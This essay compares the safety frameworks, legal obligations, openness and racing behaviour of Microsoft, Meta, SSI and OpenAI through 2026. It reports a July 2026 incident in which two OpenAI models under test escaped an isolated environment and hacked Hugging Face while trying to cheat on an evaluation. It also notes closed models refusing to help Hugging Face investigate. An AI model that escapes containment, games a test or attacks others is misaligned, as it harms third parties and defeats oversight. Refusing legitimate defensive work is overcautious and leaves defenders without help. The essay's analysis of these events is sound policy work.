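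OpenAI's goal for March 2028, a true automated AI researcher, is close to the capability at which its own framework requires it to stop. The goal and the framework are consistent only if the safeguards are ready first. Pachocki says automated researchers will help develop those safeguards, so OpenAI would be relying on systems near the threshold to make crossing that threshold safe.

OpenAI's and Microsoft's commitments both take competitors' actions into account. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but only if it says so publicly and judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Microsoft considers how much danger its model adds to that of tools already available, including open-weights models. Each model may well add little danger, but a series of such decisions can still make the world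 much more dangerous.

### Safe Superintelligence and the Superalignment pledge

METR is a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do by themselves. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published frontier safety frameworks, including Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI but not SSI. SSI's main commitment, made in its founding statement of June 2024, is to advance safety and capabilities together, raising capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. As of early December 2026, SSI had published no framework, safety test or alignment method.

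Outsiders cannot check whether SSI is keeping safety ahead of capabilities, as it pledged, because the founders did not say how they would measure either. A model can do harm before its release, and SSI expects to increase its computing power tenfold within a year. That weakens any argument that SSI needs no safety framework yet because frameworks mostly govern releases and it has released nothing.

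Sutskever had already made a much more precise promise at OpenAI. In July 2023, he and Jan Leike began leading its Superalignment team, which aimed to solve the main technical problems of controlling superintelligence within four years. OpenAI pledged the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by that month. Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", and Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to its promised share.

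OpenAI had named a fraction and a period, so people could see that it had fallen short. Its later commitments on superintelligence are harder to check. In November 2025, it wrote that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to robustly align and control them. It gave no test for "robustly", and the sentence covers deployment but not training or internal use.

### Legal force and outside checks

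Governments have made some of these voluntary documents partly binding. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, a small sum for Microsoft or Meta. A company with no known revenue, such as SSI, can legally train a very powerful model without publishing a framework.

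The law also leaves the content of the framework largely to the company. A developer would clearly break its own rules if it skipped a required test or released a model it had rated too dangerous. A violation would be much harder to prove if executives had simply been too optimistic about their safeguards.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires more of its signatories, including assessing specified risks and reporting to the EU's AI Office. Microsoft and OpenAI were among the first signatories in August 2025. Meta had refused the month before, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the EU's AI Act. SSI was not on the list of first signatories. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do.

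The EU code seems to have influenced what Microsoft tests for. Microsoft added loss of control and harmful manipulation in its February 2026 revision, which it described in its change log as a response to the code and to the California and New York laws. Meta, which did not sign the code, added loss of control two months later but not manipulation. The omission is notable because Meta runs Facebook and Instagram and wants to give everyone a personal agent.

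In July 2023, Microsoft (2023) promised that before it released any new, highly capable model it had trained itself, outside experts would test the model, including for dangerous capabilities. Its current framework is looser, because internal experts who are independent of the development team decide whether to involve outsiders, who sometimes only review tests that Microsoft has already done.

Microsoft has agreed to let the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test its models, according to IT Pro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. It will also work with Britain's AI Security Institute on ways to evaluate dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them. OpenAI has had agreements with both governments' institutes since 2024. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware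 secured a commitment that a safety committee of its board could halt a release. This is a stronger check than anything in Microsoft's or Meta's framework, though the committee's members are OpenAI directors.

Suleyman wants laboratories to tell "responsible third parties" how capable their models are. He told Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*, that the obstacles to placing evaluators inside companies were finding a neutral body, defining its work, setting a date and settling the details with regulators. These are real difficulties, but Microsoft could start by restoring its 2023 promise in full.

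The best-known independent grades come from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter limits on advanced AI. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* puts OpenAI, but not Meta, in the leading group with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Anthropic has the highest overall grade and leads in five of the six areas, while OpenAI leads in risk assessment because of its broader set of tests. In the previous edition, from December 2025, the institute gave OpenAI a C+ and Meta a D, and did not grade Microsoft or SSI.

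These grades partly reward disclosure. The institute sends companies a survey of 34 questions, 16 of which are about whistleblowing policies. A high grade is therefore good evidence that a company has procedures and describes them, but weaker evidence that its models are safe.

### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI has the longest record of written commitments among the four and the most serious known failure. In July 2026, two of its models under test broke out of an isolated environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing code and models. They were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct* (2026). Microsoft's code would forbid such an attack, but OpenAI did not want its models to behave this way either. The incident was a failure of containment, which a better-written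 rule would not have prevented.

The timing also exposes a weakness in commitments that apply mainly at release. Developers have to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, and they often do so before adding safeguards. Meta's framework, for example, says that its assessments typically use a version of the model without safeguards. A laboratory may therefore be running the most dangerous version of a model when it knows least about what the model can do.

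OpenAI's defenders can reply that a company's failures are visible partly because it looks for them and publishes them. This argument has some merit, because Microsoft, Meta and SSI may have similar problems that they have not found or disclosed. The absence of such reports from them is therefore very weak evidence that their models are safer.

The reply is weaker for the breach itself, which harmed another company and would have been hard to keep quiet. It also does not show that OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. Candour helps others learn from a failure, and punishing OpenAI for its candour by treating silent competitors as safer would be a mistake. But OpenAI also has the most ambitious published timetable for automating AI research, and that timetable depends on keeping capable agents contained.

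| Organisation | Rules for model behaviour | Dangerous-capability thresholds | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Draft code, meant to guide models from 2027 | Five risks, but no levels yet for loss of control or manipulation | Signed the EU code; testing agreements with American and British government bodies |
| Meta | Model spec promised in April 2026 | Three risk areas, including loss of control | Refused the EU code in 2025; consults outside experts where it thinks appropriate |
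| SSI | None published | None published | None known |
| OpenAI | Model Spec, used in training | Three risk areas, including self-improvement | Signed the EU code; government testing agreements; board committee can halt a release |

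## Openness and the question of racing

Outsiders can judge whether a developer keeps its safety commitments only if they can see some of its work. A developer reveals the most by releasing a model's weights, which lets anyone download, run and change the model. It can also publish its research, or keep everything private except from a few evaluators it chooses.

### Open weights

Meta used to be the most open of the four. It launched its Llama models with open weights in February 2023. Fortune (2026) recounts that the models gave Meta influence over other developers' work, even while rivals earned more by selling access to closed models. Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that Meta could afford to release the weights because its business did not depend on selling access. From Llama 2 onwards, the licence required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to get Meta's permission, which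 affected few firms besides Meta's largest rivals.

Zuckerberg was more guarded in his July 2025 letter on personal superintelligence. He wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Consistent with this, Meta kept the weights of its first Muse model, Muse Spark, private in April 2026 and offered developers only a preview for selected partners. Fortune (2026) considered this more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called the release a clean break with Llama, although Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would include open models later.

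He began to keep that promise in August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, and wrote that American open models should be the best in the world. Meta now seems to decide model by model whether to release openly. Caution about dangerous capabilities or a wish to protect an expensive investment could explain this pattern, and Meta's releases so far do not show which matters more.

OpenAI has become slightly more open, though it keeps its most advanced models closed. In August 2025 it released gpt-oss, two models with open weights and a permissive licence, its first open language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Before the release, its researchers retrained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, since an attacker could do the same. They reported that it still fell short of the "high" level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In October 2025 OpenAI added two open models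 that check content against rules the user writes.

Microsoft is harder to classify as open or closed. It sells access to MAI-Thinking-1, but it has released open weights for its small Phi models and, in April 2025, for MAI-DS-R1, a retrained version of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. It also led the industry's main defence of open weights, a letter of 24 July 2026, addressed in effect to the American government. Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, had just released Kimi K3, an open model that nearly matched the best closed American models. 吕 (2026) reported in *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？* that officials in Washington were trying to restrict open releases on security grounds.

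Meta was among the letter's 25 original signatories. OpenAI and Google joined over the following weekend and Anthropic did not, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Microsoft eventually counted more than 270 signatories. They argued that relying only on closed models "is not inherently safe", because such models can also fail or be compromised by attackers (quoted in Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). The letter concerned what governments should allow and did not oblige anyone to release anything, so OpenAI could sign it and keep its best models closed.

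Axios suggests that a company's position on open weights tends to follow from how it makes money. Every additional model creates demand for Nvidia's chips. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to models that nobody else has, and both were preparing to sell shares to the public. 吕 reads Microsoft's signature as a hedge, because the company owns a large part of OpenAI but also earns cloud revenue from customers who run open models, and it does not want to depend on one closed supplier. These interests are a reason to give little weight to the number of companies arguing for open weights, though they don't make the arguments wrong.

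### Whether openness is safer

Microsoft also joined the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia launched on 27 July 2026 to build and share open tools for AI security. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* does not list OpenAI, Meta or SSI among the founding members. Meta's absence is more surprising than OpenAI's, because Meta had signed the letter three days earlier.

The alliance had more than 120 members by 4 August. Companies can share tools and incident reports through it without making any of their models open. Microsoft's contributions include PyRIT, which automates attacks on an AI system to find its weaknesses, and RAMPART, which turns past incidents into tests that developers can rerun whenever they change their software. NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* also describes a plan for members to report incidents and near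 misses in confidence, so that others can learn from them.

The founders based much of their case on the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models that month. When Hugging Face tried to investigate the attack, commercial closed models refused to help because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers to analyse more than 17,000 actions by the intruders.

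This is good evidence that defenders sometimes need a model they control, but weaker evidence that developers should open their most capable models. GLM 5.2 was good enough for the job, and a closed developer could give vetted defenders a version that refuses fewer requests.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes the main argument against releasing weights, which is that a developer cannot recall or update them afterwards. A developer that keeps a safe model closed for too long can therefore correct the mistake by opening it later, but one that opens a dangerous model cannot undo the release. OpenAI's hostile retraining of gpt-oss was a sensible response to this problem, though it could cover only the methods its researchers thought of.

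Zuckerberg's strongest reason for openness is political. He says open models keep power from concentrating in a few hands, which is part of his argument for a balance of power. Open models do let a university or a small country use AI without a large company's consent. But the biggest models need far more computing power than most people can afford, so open weights spread power mainly among organisations that already have a lot of it.

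### Research and outside access

Long before he founded SSI, Sutskever wrote in a 2016 email, which OpenAI later published, that it would make sense for the company to become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". In its 2018 charter, OpenAI likewise predicted that safety concerns would lead it to publish less, but would make sharing safety research more important. With GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI stopped disclosing a new model's size and training methods, citing competition as well as safety.

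SSI applies the idea more strictly and has shared almost nothing. If it has found a way for models to keep learning after training, publishing the method would give it to every other laboratory, including careless ones. That is a serious reason to keep the method secret, but not to withhold a safety test or a description of what SSI would do if a model misbehaved, since neither would help a rival much.

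The other three publish selectively. Microsoft, for example, put its medical study through review at *Science* but compared MAI-Base-2 with OpenAI's model in private.

A lab can get outside scrutiny without releasing its weights or methods by letting evaluators in. SSI has shown that this is practical by letting Nvidia examine its research before Nvidia invested. An investor looks for signs of progress, though, and would have little reason to report a danger to anyone else. SSI could give a safety institute the same access.

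### What the four have said about racing

In his essay announcing Microsoft's team, Suleyman wrote that "we reject narratives about a race to AGI" and presented the work as part of a much longer human effort to improve life. He also described a "collective action problem", in which less safe kinds of superintelligence could develop faster and operate more freely. He thought solving it would require companies and governments to coordinate.

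These two passages are hard to reconcile. If carelessness makes a developer faster, a careful developer falls behind and will feel pressure to stop being careful, whatever it calls the situation. Suleyman himself acknowledged the "immense competitive pressure". He also told potential recruits that the team had a new cluster of Nvidia chips running and that he wanted the team to be the best place in the world to build AI.

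Zuckerberg, by contrast, told staff in the June 2025 memo that founded Meta Superintelligence Labs that he would do what it took for Meta to "lead the way".

SSI said at its founding that its business model would insulate safety and progress from short-term commercial pressure, a promise that 余 repeats in an account of the Nvidia deal. SSI has no customers, so it avoids that pressure, but it still fears that another laboratory will reach superintelligence first, and investors who have put in billions of dollars will eventually want a result.

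OpenAI once made the most demanding promise of the four labs. Its charter committed it to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. OpenAI was concerned that late-stage AGI development could become a race without time for adequate safety precautions. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

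The clause addresses the right problem, since a leader with nobody close behind it can slow down. But OpenAI decides whether a rival is safe enough and close enough, and it has a strong incentive to say no. The clause is also written for a case in which one project is ahead of the others, but several laboratories are now close together. Anthropic, which gets higher safety grades than OpenAI, is the obvious candidate for a rival to assist, and OpenAI has continued to compete with it.

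### The dispute of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had worked at OpenAI, publicly resigned and accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that many researchers at the two companies did believe AI could wipe out humanity. He put the risk within the next decade at more than 10 percent.

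Altman told OpenAI's staff that week that the company was considering slowing its most advanced work, perhaps together with other laboratories. He gave an interview to Fortune on 11 September, and *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026) reported it the next day. Asked why he did not sit down with the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and SpaceX to agree on a safety plan, Altman said, "I think that will happen." He called a 10 percent risk of catastrophe unacceptable. He also doubted that developers could make models much more capable without better ways to understand, monitor and align them.

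In a plan published on 12 September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators permanent access to the company on the same terms as employees, which goes further than any known outside check at the four organisations. He also wanted developers to improve their models more slowly, first through common standards among companies in democratic countries and then through agreements with authoritarian states. Rival companies that agree to hold back a product may break competition law, so he said some kinds of coordination would need government support. President Trump called the doomsday scenarios exaggerated.

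Meta's Alexandr Wang took a softer position and did not call for a slowdown. 格隆汇's *Meta首席AI官：AI能力加速发展，行业需审慎前行* (2026) reported on 13 September that he wanted the whole industry to act with care, because alignment had to keep up with fast-growing capabilities.

Suleyman responded on 14 September, the day Microsoft released its draft code of conduct. He told Herrera that it was time for laboratories to coordinate, by which he meant disclosing their models' capabilities to third parties. He dismissed Hubinger's estimate as unhelpful and would not say whether Microsoft was involved in a pact. Disclosure is a much smaller step than the one Amodei proposed, because a laboratory could report every advance promptly without slowing down.

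Zuckerberg replied within a day or so. According to Kanchwala, he opposed pausing capabilities until safety research catches up, and argued that each laboratory can act on its own. He reasoned that customers already push developers towards alignment and that companies face heavy liability if their models do harm. Meta had delayed Muse by several months to strengthen its safety and security, without first asking others to do the same. He said other laboratories could also bring in outside reviewers, as Meta does in several areas.

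Meta deserves credit for delaying Muse, because months matter in this market. But delaying a release need not slow development, which is what Amodei wanted, because a company can keep training stronger models while it holds back a finished one. Meta released Muse Wonder only about a month after the Muse app. Meta was also behind the leaders at the time, so it had no lead to give up by waiting.

Liability does put some pressure on developers. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that OpenAI faces a class action over the breach of Hugging Face. But a lawsuit comes after the damage, and no company could pay for a catastrophe of the kind Hubinger had in mind. Customers can punish an agent that fails them more easily than one that harms strangers on their behalf.

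### What came of the pact

In mid-September, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, disclosed that the company had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks. Kitson (2026) relayed the news from Bloomberg in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*. The most concrete public result, though, was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September, whose chief architect was Zuckerberg.

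The idea for the accord came out of a conversation between Zuckerberg and House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for China's president, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Zuckerberg discussed it with Nvidia's Jensen Huang and sent round a draft before a lunch at the White House. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), which adds that "super intelligence" was Trump's preferred name for AI in general. SSI and Microsoft did not sign, although Microsoft's Satya Nadella was at the lunch.

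The signatories promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, stop the models from hacking other systems, accept independent audits and have a board committee review progress. The one-page text sets no penalties or timetable. Trump called it "morally binding".

The collective agreement covers controls and audits but does not commit the companies to slowing down. Each still sets its own pace, which explains how Zuckerberg could draft the agreement two weeks after arguing that laboratories can act alone. Even Amodei, the best-known advocate of a slower pace, said after the meeting that the companies must work together to win the AI race and "win safely".

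Microsoft's absence is awkward for Suleyman, who had just called for coordination and disclosure to third parties, because independent audits would have been a step towards both. One missing signature on an unenforceable text drafted by a competitor doesn't show much, and Microsoft has accepted outside testing elsewhere. Still, three of the four companies had released models, and Microsoft, which rejects the idea of a race, was the only one of those three that did not sign.

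### Whether building superintelligence is racing

Many critics consider a company to be racing if it forms a superintelligence team, recruits from its rivals and buys large clusters of chips, whatever its chief executive writes. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR after the White House meeting that "race dynamics" were driving unsafe decisions by frontier developers and that the public bore the consequences. He wanted legal liability and regulation to change those dynamics.

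Pascal's complaint is more precise than the general one. Companies often compete without endangering anyone, but competition becomes a dangerous race when developers take risks they would otherwise avoid because they fear someone else will get there first. Chips and hiring are poor evidence of such a race. Microsoft would want its own models even if nobody else were pursuing superintelligence, because it wants to be self-sufficient and cut costs.

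Developers often reply that they must be at the frontier to influence how others behave, and this argument has some merit. Only a laboratory with frontier models can embed evaluators alongside them, as Amodei proposes, and show competitors that the arrangement works. A company far behind can make almost any promise without having it tested.

The accord is a counterexample, however, because Zuckerberg drafted it about two weeks before Meta released its first frontier-class model. His influence evidently came from Meta's size and his access to politicians. California and the European Union have shaped safety frameworks without training any frontier models. A developer can also use the reply to justify every new model.

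Better evidence would come from decisions in which safety and speed conflict. A developer is racing if it shortens its tests after a rival's launch or relaxes a threshold because a competitor has released something similar. If it holds back a strong model while it is ahead, or supports a binding rule that would make it lose its lead, its claim to be shaping norms becomes much more believable.

OpenAI has the most troubling record on this test. According to Duball's summary, The New York Times found company emails in which OpenAI executives pressed for faster model testing months before the breach of Hugging Face, while staff concerns about security went unheeded. Altman has talked of slowing down, but that is weaker evidence of restraint than an actual delay. Meta can at least cite the months it spent on Muse. SSI has released nothing, so it has had no launch to postpone, and outsiders cannot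 see the decisions it makes during training.

Microsoft has not yet had to decide whether to pause work on a model that leads the field, because it has not had one. Its promise to pause for unmanageable risks would be easier to believe if the company published, for every major model, how long safety testing took, what the testers found and whether anyone asked them to finish sooner.
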